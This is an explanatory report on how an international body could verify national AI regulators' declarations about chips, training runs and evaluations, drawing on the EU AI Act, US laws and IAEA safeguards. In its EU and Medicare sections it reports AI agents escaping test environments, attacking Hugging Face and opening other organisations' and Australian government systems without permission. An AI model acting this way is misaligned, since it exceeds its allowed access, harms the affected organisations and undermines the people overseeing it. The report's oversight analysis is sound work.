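# How states can check what national AI regulators report to an international body

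## Why would an international body depend on national regulators, and what can be wrong with their reports?

International verification of AI supervision means that states, or a body they set up, check what governments claim about the companies that build and run advanced AI systems on their territory. This is still mostly a proposal, and no international body yet collects such claims worldwide and tests them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, had asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. A few months earlier, OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, had supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to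 The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (November 2026) describes the division of work between the UN, national governments and independent evaluators as unsettled.

An international body might well learn about AI firms secondhand. A firm reports facts to its national regulator, the domestic authority that supervises AI firms and reports on them abroad. The regulator uses them to prepare a declaration, a formal statement of facts that the state submits to the international body. The body assesses the declaration and passes its findings to the other member states. A minister in one of those states who wants to know how many chips a rival's companies own relies on these findings without having seen the chips, and quite possibly nobody at the international body has seen them either.

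Here, the host state is the state whose regulator, firms or sites are being checked, and the verifier is the international body or other government that checks them.

### What a regulator would report

In an invented example, a state has three AI firms. For one quarter of the year, its regulator declares 100,000 AI chips: 60,000 at Firm A, 30,000 at Firm B and 10,000 at Firm C. It also declares which models the firms trained on those chips during the quarter and how they used them.

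An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Large firms install thousands of them in data centres. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, with the chips repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help a user break into a computer network.

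Some of these items are much easier for an outsider to check than others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, lists things a verifier could track, including the number of chips in use, their energy consumption and location, training data, and whether AI systems follow declared protocols. Chips are physical objects that someone can count, but according to the brief, current techniques are inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to an outside party.

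### Certifying the state and leaving the firms to it

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) make a detailed case for an international body that does not deal directly with firms. Their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would develop minimum standards with national regulators and then certify jurisdictions. A certificate would go to a state and its system of supervision, never to a firm or a single AI project. To earn it, a state would have to write the standards into its own law and show that it can reliably enforce them. The model comes from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, which audit governments in a comparable way. Trade restrictions on states without a certificate would put pressure on them to take part.

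National regulators would hold most of the detailed information. In one version of the standards, a developer would have to file with its domestic regulator before building any model that takes more than, say, 10^24 FLOP to train. The filing would cover the training procedure, the data and the hardware, and the regulator would have the technical means to check that the project ran on that hardware. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 chips would account for every chip they bought and report customers who train the most advanced models.

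If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second (an assumed round figure), Firm A's 60,000 chips perform 2.4 × 10^19 per second and pass the first threshold, 10^24 operations, in under twelve hours. A regulator that kept this 2023 example figure would receive more filings than it could handle, but Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it over time.

Less information would go abroad. States would give the IAIO information about their domestic regulation, but the proposal includes an international register of chips and their owners only as an option. The certificate would therefore cover the regulator's legal powers and competence but not the accuracy of the 60,000 figure, and a certified regulator could still report a wrong number.

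One reason for an international body to depend on national regulators is the fear of spreading laboratory secrets. Checking the safety of an advanced model may require access to its internals and details of how its developer trained it. International staff with that access could take the knowledge home, or store it where a rival state's hackers could copy it. Trager and colleagues think such leaks would be likely if an international body scrutinised the most advanced firms, and they cite the belief that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to discover technological secrets. A domestic regulator would act as a "firewall" between the laboratory and the international authorities.

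Their other reason is that national regulators can act faster. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where the response depends on great-power politics. A domestic regulator deals with the firm directly and can threaten to revoke its licence.

The secrecy argument seems sound for models but much weaker for chips. The number of processors a laboratory has reveals little about how it trains its systems, though disclosing it may not be harmless. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even information about location or computing capacity could inadvertently reveal other strategically sensitive information. The argument from speed supports using national regulators as enforcers, but it doesn't give anyone abroad a reason to believe their reports.

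The proposal makes an exception for states that cannot afford a capable regulator. At such a state's request, the IAIO would monitor its firms directly, and the state would remain responsible only for legal penalties. In support, Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to a lift-maintenance company and said that a notice might be less credible if it said the owner of the house had inspected the lift. His point also counts against the rest of the design, because the states with the largest AI industries would still monitor their own firms.

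### What the body would see, and what it would have to believe

Nobody has built an international AI inspectorate, so the following comparison is a sketch of what one could observe if states let it in.

| Subject | What an international inspectorate could see for itself | What it would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The machines in the halls it visits | That the firm has no other hall |
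| Training runs | The firm's logs and the code on its machines | That the logs cover every run |
| Model evaluations | A model's answers to the inspectors' own tests | That the firm handed over the model it really uses |
| The national regulator | Its legal powers, staff and files | That nobody removed a file before the visit |

A body set up on the IAIO plan would start in the position described in the bottom row of the table. It would rely on the regulator's reports about chips, training runs and evaluations, plus whatever it could learn from other sources.

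The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also starts with what a state declares, but it compares this with other information. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams of information: what the state provides, what the agency collects through inspections and other field work, and everything else, from news reports to what states volunteer about one another. The system works because these streams overlap, so the agency can check one against another. An AI body with only regulators' declarations would have nothing to compare them with. Krawec also considers an AI counterpart of the nuclear inventory, a list of all the hardware in a data centre, and rates its feasibility as low for now because no central authority exists that could demand it.

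### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete, and the same distinction applies to AI. A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the state should have declared. In its training slides, the IAEA links correctness to assurance that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material, and completeness to assurance that no undeclared material exists.

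The distinction is clearest if we treat a declaration as a list of items rather than a total. Suppose the invented state's regulator lists 100,000 chips by serial number, and a verifier finds every one of them where it should be. The list is then correct. But if Firm A has another 8,000 chips in a building that appears on no list, the list is still correct but incomplete.

Completeness is harder to check than correctness, because a verifier can visit the sites a report lists but has to search everywhere else to confirm that nothing was left out. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can use its own means, such as satellite images, to make out the broad shape of another's investment in computing and electricity supply, but has no reliable way to learn in detail what the other state's computers are doing. Examining the AI products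 that the host state's firms sell would not help much either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that such checks would miss large systems that never face the public, such as those used in disinformation farms and cyber-attack operations.

An omission is a fault only if the rules required the item. The IAIO proposal covers civilian AI, so a complete declaration could leave out chips that the invented state's army runs under its own authority. Small sites could also be left out. With a threshold of 1,000 chips, an operator with 900 in each of ten halls might not have to report any of them, although it holds 9,000 in total, nearly as many as Firm C. Trager and colleagues suggested that rules take account of how close together the chips are and how fast the connections between them run. To interpret a clean declaration, a member state needs to know what it was supposed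 to contain.

### Five ways for a report to fail

Here are five faults that could lie behind the invented state's declaration, each with the property that it damages in this instance.

1. The firm deceives the regulator. Firm A files 60,000 chips and keeps 8,000 more in a hall that a subsidiary rents (completeness).
2. The regulator lacks the skill to notice. Firm B's evaluation misses a dangerous ability in its new model, and the regulator, unable to repeat the test, reports the model as safe (correctness).
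3. The regulator is too close to the firm. Firm C persuades former colleagues at the regulator to treat one large training run as two small ones that nobody has to declare (completeness).
4. The government alters or withholds data. The regulator counts 120,000 chips, and a ministry strikes out 20,000 that it would rather not discuss (completeness).
5. Someone changes the data after submission. An intruder in the international body's database turns Firm B's 30,000 chips into 20,000 (correctness).

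Most of these faults could, with small changes, damage the other property instead. For example, Firm A might list chips it had already sold, or the ministry might falsify the date of a training run. In the first four cases, the declaration itself could look normal. The minister abroad reads "100,000 chips" and a reassuring line about Firm B's model, whichever of these faults lies behind them.

Ordinary auditing is least able to handle deception by a firm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits, which Brundage and colleagues devised. The top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample chips, and monitoring that could detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues call the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates visits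 to data centres as deployable now. A visit would show whether Firm A's declared halls hold 60,000 chips, but it would do little about a hall the inspectors had never heard of.

Inspectors' lack of skill matters more for AI than for nuclear material. An inspector can count centrifuges or measure a uranium sample without being able to design a bomb. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), judging what an AI system can do is different in kind, because it requires an inspector as capable as the inspected. A report can be wrong even if nobody in the chain is lying. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that many properties of advanced models are hard to verify even for their own developers, so Firm B may believe every word of the evaluation it files.

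A regulator that lacks expertise can hire people who understand the technology, but doing so may make it less independent. Trager and colleagues note that the expertise needed to write standards sits largely in a small number of private organisations, and they call industry capture of standards bodies, in which the industry comes to control the body that sets its rules, an ever-present concern. A regulator that recruits from Firm C will understand Firm C's training runs, but it may also see them the way Firm C does. The same problem could arise in the United States, where the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator in the style of FINRA, the body through which American securities brokers police their own trade under government oversight. Such a regulator might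 be better informed than a ministry, but it is doubtful that foreign governments would trust its figures more.

Government interference is a difficult problem for the whole IAIO design, because the firewall that keeps laboratory secrets from leaving the country would also stop unwelcome facts. The motive is plausible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that some actors may see a strategic advantage in breaking an agreement, and it treats the risk of defection as substantial. Even a skilled and independent regulator is no protection if its declaration passes through a ministry before leaving the country. The other member states also cannot expect Firm A to protest, because it may be glad to see its capacity understated.

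Changes made after submission are a smaller problem, and the best tools exist for detecting them. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. If every member state receives the declaration's hash on the day the regulator submits it, anyone can later recompute the hash from the stored file and detect the change from 30,000 to 20,000. Only the holder of a secret key can make a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, so a signed declaration can be traced to the regulator's key. Records with these protections are tamper-evident, meaning that people can notice any alteration afterwards. They are not necessarily tamper-resistant, meaning hard to alter in the first place. For example, a paper seal on a door shows that someone has opened it but does little to keep them out.

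Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the figures were true when the regulator signed them. If Firm A hid 8,000 chips in June, the signature on the June declaration will still be valid years later, even though the declaration omits those chips.

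## What is reported about AI across borders today, and who checks it?

In December 2026, the information about AI that is reported across borders is a mixture of company documents, incident notices and answers to questionnaires. Firms send much of it directly, rather than through a national regulator. No international body receives anything like the invented state's declaration of 100,000 chips.

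### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a working system of international reporting on AI. It binds 27 countries, and both national regulators and firms report under it to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the Commission and national authorities divide the work. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. It also supervises the systems these providers build on their own models, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems, such as programs that sort job applications.

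Under the Act, every member state must report to the Commission every two years on how much money and staff its national authorities have and whether that is enough. Each year, the authorities report any banned uses of AI they found and what they did about them, and the state reports the fines it imposed. The authorities should also tell the Commission immediately about serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing.

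Other member states provide a partial check. When one country's authority acts against a product, its counterparts elsewhere normally have three months to object, and the Commission then decides whether the authority was right. This can correct a regulator that acted wrongly, but it is much less useful when a regulator did nothing, because there is no measure to object to.

The Act largely bypasses national regulators for the models that worry governments most. A provider tallies its own training compute and must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, the Act presumes a "systemic risk", or possible harm across the whole EU market. Firm A's 60,000 chips would reach that threshold in about five days at the speed assumed earlier.

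Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the other duties. All providers must prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for weaknesses, protect them against cyberattack, and document and report serious incidents. The AI Office gets most documents on request and incident reports after serious incidents, with no quarterly reporting. A provider must record how much computing went into a training run, but it doesn't have to file an inventory of its chips, so the AI Office would hold no equivalent of the 60,000 figure.

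### How the Commission has used its powers since August

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office began by sending companies requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, noted that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary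 of their training data. The recipients included Chinese firms, according to Arab48.

According to Mondaq, each request must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. However, someone still has to discover that an answer left something out.

Events in the summer showed how hard that is. AI agents are programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself, often using the internet. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts how, starting on 9 July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions from its own records. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently because of this attack, and found three cases in which Claude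 had entered other organisations' systems. A firm that had not done such a review would have had nothing to report.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that firms did report incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. A firm can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, even if the threat of a fine might deter it from hiding one.

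The Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It sent more questions on 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

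In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So the Commission had not yet used its power to evaluate either company's models, the power that would let it test a claim itself.

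The AI Office does seem to be preparing to use it. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published by the Office, covers how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Mätzler lists the channels the Office has opened for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build on other firms' models. These channels may matter more than they seem to, because an employee's tip or a customer's complaint would give the Office something to compare with a provider's account.

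It is unclear whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore doubt it applies. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another route, treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the specialists are right, the incident reports could meet the legal requirements and still omit what governments most wanted to know.

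Several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers think the scheme relies too heavily on the firms. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, they pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. This criticism seems fair. But the EU can question a firm directly and has the legal power to test its model, an advantage that a body dependent on national regulators would lack.

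### Treaties, questionnaires and the UN

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 24, every state that joins must report to a conference of the treaty's member states within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies. This is closer to the invented example than the EU's rules on general-purpose models are, because a government reports to other governments about its own supervision.

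But no state has to submit such a report yet. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and cannot take effect until at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Even if five had ratified it on the opening day, their first reports would not have been due before January 2027. The treaty provides no inspectors to check the reports, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A truthful report could therefore leave those activities out, as with the chips run by the invented state's army.

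The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, collects reports from companies. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer an OECD questionnaire about how they follow the code, including how they identify risks, secure their models and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers for anyone to compare and invites yearly updates. A firm that publishes a false answer risks embarrassment if an employee contradicts it. But firms can decline to take part, and the OECD doesn't visit them to check whether their answers are true.

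The UN's bodies have a smaller role in reporting. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 experts are to summarise existing research on AI once a year, and governments discuss AI policy at the Dialogue. Neither body has a mandate to receive declarations from regulators or to inspect anyone. According to Uuk, Virkkunen has said that the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and the signatories of the open letter want the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed. The Board is still a proposal, as is the International AI Organization, which would certify national regulators.

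### Joint testing by national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models themselves, and some of these institutes work together. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of tests on Llama 3.1, a model from the US company Meta. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This makes it harder for an international body to compare evaluations from different regulators, because two honest institutes may report different scores for the same model.

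Llama 3.1 was a convenient choice because Meta had published the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so each institute could run its own copy. To test a model whose weights are unpublished, the institutes depend on the developer for access. The American and British institutes jointly tested such models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same period, and had to assume that the companies went on to sell the same models.

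Joint testing is the only arrangement described here in which officials of one state routinely examine the products of another state's firms. It produces evidence only about the models the institutes receive, so it can't reveal a training run that a company never mentioned. Firms have mostly given access by agreement, not because a foreign government could demand it.

### Audits and pledges in the United States

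The United States matters most for any such scheme because OpenAI and Anthropic are American. Its states have gone further than the federal government in writing duties into law.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, by default every three months. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. A national regulator could forward reports made under either law abroad, but both laws direct them to state offices, and neither requires anyone to tell a foreign government.

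These reports still come from the firm itself. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which calls for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could catch some of the faults in the invented declaration, such as Firm B's inadequate evaluation, before the regulator passed it on. To find Firm A's hidden hall, the auditor would probably need access beyond the sites and records that Firm A chose to present. California's registry of auditors may help a foreign government find out who did an audit, but registration is weak evidence that the audit was good.

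The US federal government has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

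Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that laboratories admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Of the American measures, this one could produce the best evidence, because someone working inside the company may notice a training run or an escaped agent that does not appear in any filing. The pledge's value to a foreign government, however, depends on who can dismiss the evaluators and whether they may tell anyone abroad what they see.

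### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both countries' announcements. In its announcement, the United States promised the next exchange by November and referred to AI as "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led the first session in September.

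The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* then reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session. That report supports counting the session as scheduled, but not as held.

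The channel falls far short of verification. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without an agreed threshold, silence would be hard to interpret. If Beijing heard nothing for a year, that might mean no American model had caused a serious incident, nobody had noticed one, or Washington had decided an incident was not serious enough to report.

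Bessent said after Shenzhen that the two leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included this, so an inspector would have no text to check against.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government was told on 10 September.

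For at least a month, and perhaps nearly three, the company did not know what its agent had done. The Australian government found out between ten days and about six weeks after the company did.

A duty to notify through regulators could have shortened only the second delay. Suppose OpenAI had been required to tell an American regulator within three days, and the regulator to tell Australia within three more. If OpenAI found out on 1 August, Australia would have known by 7 August, nearly five weeks earlier than it did. If OpenAI found out on 31 August, Australia would have known four days earlier. The duty would also have left a dated record outside the company, and a regulator that received every such notice could count them and warn other countries whose systems the same agent might have entered. That would partly provide the overall picture that Virkkunen says the Commission lacks.

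The first delay would have remained, since OpenAI could not report in June what it discovered in August. Somebody would have to monitor the agents more closely while they run to shorten it. Passing the notice through a regulator would not have made it more reliable either, because the regulator would at first have had only OpenAI's account to forward. Sending the notice through two governments also gives each of them an opportunity to delay or withhold it.

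The duty might not even have applied. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident in which an agent reads files it should not see fits this definition poorly, unless the files contain personal data. A treaty with a similar definition could allow a firm to leave such an incident unreported.

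The files were on Australia's own portal, so if the portal kept access logs, officials could compare OpenAI's account with them. An intrusion abroad may also leave a second record with the victim, as it did at Hugging Face. A declaration about chips would be harder for Australia to check, because undeclared processors leave no such record with other governments.

### Which arrangements rest on unchecked statements

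| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | What, and how often | Does anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, national authorities | Member states to the Commission | Resources every two years; banned uses and fines yearly; serious incidents at once | Partly: other members can object to a measure, but not to inaction |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers to the AI Office | Documents on request; serious incidents as they happen | The AI Office may evaluate models, but up to early December it had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions |
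| Council of Europe treaty | Governments to a conference of member states | Within two years of joining, then periodically; none due before 2027 | No inspectors: rests on governments' statements |
| OECD questionnaire | Companies to the OECD and the public | Voluntary answers, with yearly updates | No: rests on companies' statements |
| Joint testing | National institutes to one another | Test results, at irregular intervals | Yes, for the models that the institutes receive |
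| California and New York laws | Developers to state offices | Incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, from 2027) | The reports begin as developers' own statements |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors examine developers | Yearly, from 2028 | Yes, once the audits begin |
| White House accord | Companies, voluntarily | Internal controls and an external auditor | Only if companies keep their word |
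| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts inside the laboratories | Continuous access, if the laboratories carry out their pledges | Potentially, but with no duty to report abroad |
| US–China channel | Each government to the other | Alerts about serious incidents, with no public threshold | No published procedure: rests on governments' statements |

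## How do nuclear inspectors check a state's own accounts?

For more than fifty years, governments have sent the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, accounts of the uranium and plutonium on their territory, and it has had to decide whether to believe them. An international body for AI would face the same problem. The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, work well on material that a state has declared but much less well on material it has hidden. In the 1980s they missed almost all of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

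Most safeguards agreements follow *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), an IAEA document usually called INFCIRC/153. A state that signs such an agreement accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so that the IAEA can verify that none of it goes into weapons. The state must run its own accounting system, and the IAEA must verify that system's findings with independent measurements.

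The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the roles of the plant operator, the state and the IAEA. The operator of a nuclear plant measures the material and keeps the records. The state's nuclear authority, which corresponds to the national regulator in AI, checks the operator, sends reports to the IAEA and arranges access for inspectors. The IAEA then tests both the operator's records and the state's reports. When it decides how many days of inspection a plant needs, it considers how effective the state's system is and whether the operator is independent of that system. The IAEA may therefore inspect a country less if its national authority is effective, but it does not exempt the country from inspection.

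The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) have much lighter obligations. Each offers the IAEA a list of facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. So the full system has never applied to the United States or China, the two states that an AI body would most need to check. Other states may still take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows, such as a submarine reactor, if they inform the IAEA.

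### The reporting cycle

Since 1992 the IAEA has asked states to send design information for a nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it or authorise its construction. Under the earlier rule, states could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors compare the finished building with the drawings, and they can repeat the check at any time until they have confirmed that the plant can no longer be used.

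The drawings also help the IAEA divide a plant into "material balance areas", zones in which someone can measure all the nuclear material that comes in, goes out or stays. Each zone has its own account.

| Step | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Design information | The state describes the plant | When it decides to build or authorises construction |
| Initial report | The state lists all its nuclear material under safeguards | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect |
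| Inventory change report | The state reports what entered or left each area | Within 30 days of the end of the month of the change |
| Physical inventory listing | The state lists every batch that the operator found in a stocktake | With the material balance report |
| Material balance report | The state compares the stocktake with the books | Within 30 days of the stocktake |
| Inspection | Inspectors compare reports, records and material | After a week's notice, 24 hours' notice or none |
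| Evaluation of the state | The IAEA weighs everything it knows about the state and publishes a conclusion | Yearly |

The IAEA can find some errors in a state's accounts before it sends an inspector. When nuclear material crosses a border, the exporting and importing states both report it, and the IAEA compares the two entries. If the sender recorded 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measured 95 kg, someone has to explain the 5 kg difference. A state would need its trading partner's help to falsify its entry without causing a mismatch.

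Routine inspections are limited to the plant's records and a set of agreed "strategic points", the places where inspectors can best measure or watch the material. Inspectors can make some visits without warning, but they normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to contain more than 5% uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The host state must also approve each inspector the IAEA proposes.

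The IAEA aims to provide "credible assurances", rather than certainty, that states are keeping their agreements. It hopes the risk of early detection will deter them from cheating.

### The balance equation

The stocktake leads to a simple sum for each material balance area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Take an invented plant that turns enriched uranium into reactor fuel. It starts the period with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 48 kg, so 102 kg should remain. At the stocktake, the operator finds 101.5 kg:

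100 + 50 − 48 − 101.5 = 0.5 kg

The records show half a kilogram missing, but this is no cause for alarm. The plant handles uranium as powder and in solution, and some of it sticks to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate the amount. Every scale and laboratory test also adds a small error. The IAEA combines these errors into a standard deviation for the whole balance, which is 0.4 kg in this example.

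The usual test is whether the result lies more than two or three standard deviations from zero, which here means more than 0.8 or 1.2 kg. The missing half-kilogram is only 1.25 standard deviations from zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant that had lost nothing would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five. An agency that treated every such gap as theft would mostly accuse honest operators.

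However, this result doesn't prove that nothing was taken. If a thief had removed 0.5 kg, a test with a threshold of 0.8 kg would have caught the loss only about 23% of the time. Adding up the results from several periods makes repeated losses easier to detect. If 0.5 kg goes missing in each of four periods, the total is 2 kg, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to 0.8 kg, provided the errors in each period are independent. The total is then 2.5 standard deviations from zero and fails the stricter version of the test. But a badly calibrated scale makes the same error every time, so repetition doesn't average it out.

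Large plants are harder to check because the uncertainty grows with the amount of material. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1% when a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel closes its balance. That is 10 kg if the balance covers 1,000 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. An operator could lose that much and still report an ordinary balance, so inspectors can't rely on the yearly sum alone. For this reason, some plants update their accounts almost continuously, so that each balance covers less time and less material and a diversion is harder to hide.

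Accounts are easier to check when the material comes in countable pieces. Most reactors hold sealed fuel assemblies, so the amount unaccounted for should be exactly zero. Any other result means that somebody has made a mistake or removed something, and the IAEA investigates. AI chips would also be easier to check because they can be counted.

### Comparing the operator's measurements with the inspector's

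The equation reveals a diversion only if the diverter doesn't falsify the records. Suppose the operator of the fuel plant removes 4 kg but still records a closing stock of 101.5 kg. The balance shows the same half-kilogram missing as before. An inspector who weighs the stock finds 97.5 kg, so the inspector's own balance shows 4.5 kg missing, which is far too much to be measurement error.

Inspectors therefore measure some of the containers again and compare the results with the operator's figures. For each one, they calculate the difference as a share of the declared amount:

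relative difference = (operator's value − inspector's value) / operator's value

A store might hold 200 containers, each declared to contain 2 kg of plutonium. If the operator recorded 2.00 kg for one container and the inspector measures 1.99 kg, the 0.5% difference may mean nothing on its own, since both measurements have some error. But if the containers the inspector samples are short by an average of 0.01 kg, the IAEA multiplies that average by 200 to estimate a shortfall of 2 kg for the whole store. It then assesses whether measurement error could plausibly explain a total that large.

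An operator diverting plutonium could hide it more subtly by exaggerating how much went into waste or was lost in processing, so that the balance looks harmless. Inspectors therefore need to verify these entries as well as the stock. They also test the operator's instruments, for instance by having the operator measure standard samples supplied by the IAEA, because comparing the operator's results with their own depends on knowing how much the two should differ when nobody is cheating.

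### How many containers must an inspector check?

Measuring all 200 containers would take a long time, so inspectors draw a random sample. They first work out how many containers a diverter would have to falsify. If each container holds 2 kg, a diverter who wants 8 kg must empty at least four.

Suppose inspectors check n containers out of N. Any one falsified container escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all d falsified containers escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If b is the chance of missing the diversion that the IAEA is willing to accept, setting the two equal and solving for n gives the sampling rule:

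n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

For the store, N = 200, d = 4 and b = 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.5623, so n = 200 × 0.4377 ≈ 87.5, and the inspectors check 88 containers. The rule is a good approximation, since the exact chance of missing all four with a sample of 88 is 9.6%.

A 90% chance of detection is the highest of the three levels that the IAEA commonly uses. For a 50% chance, inspectors would need to check 32 containers, and for a 20% chance, only 11. Even a 20% chance may deter a state that would face serious consequences if caught, but it is a poor basis for telling other governments that nothing is missing.

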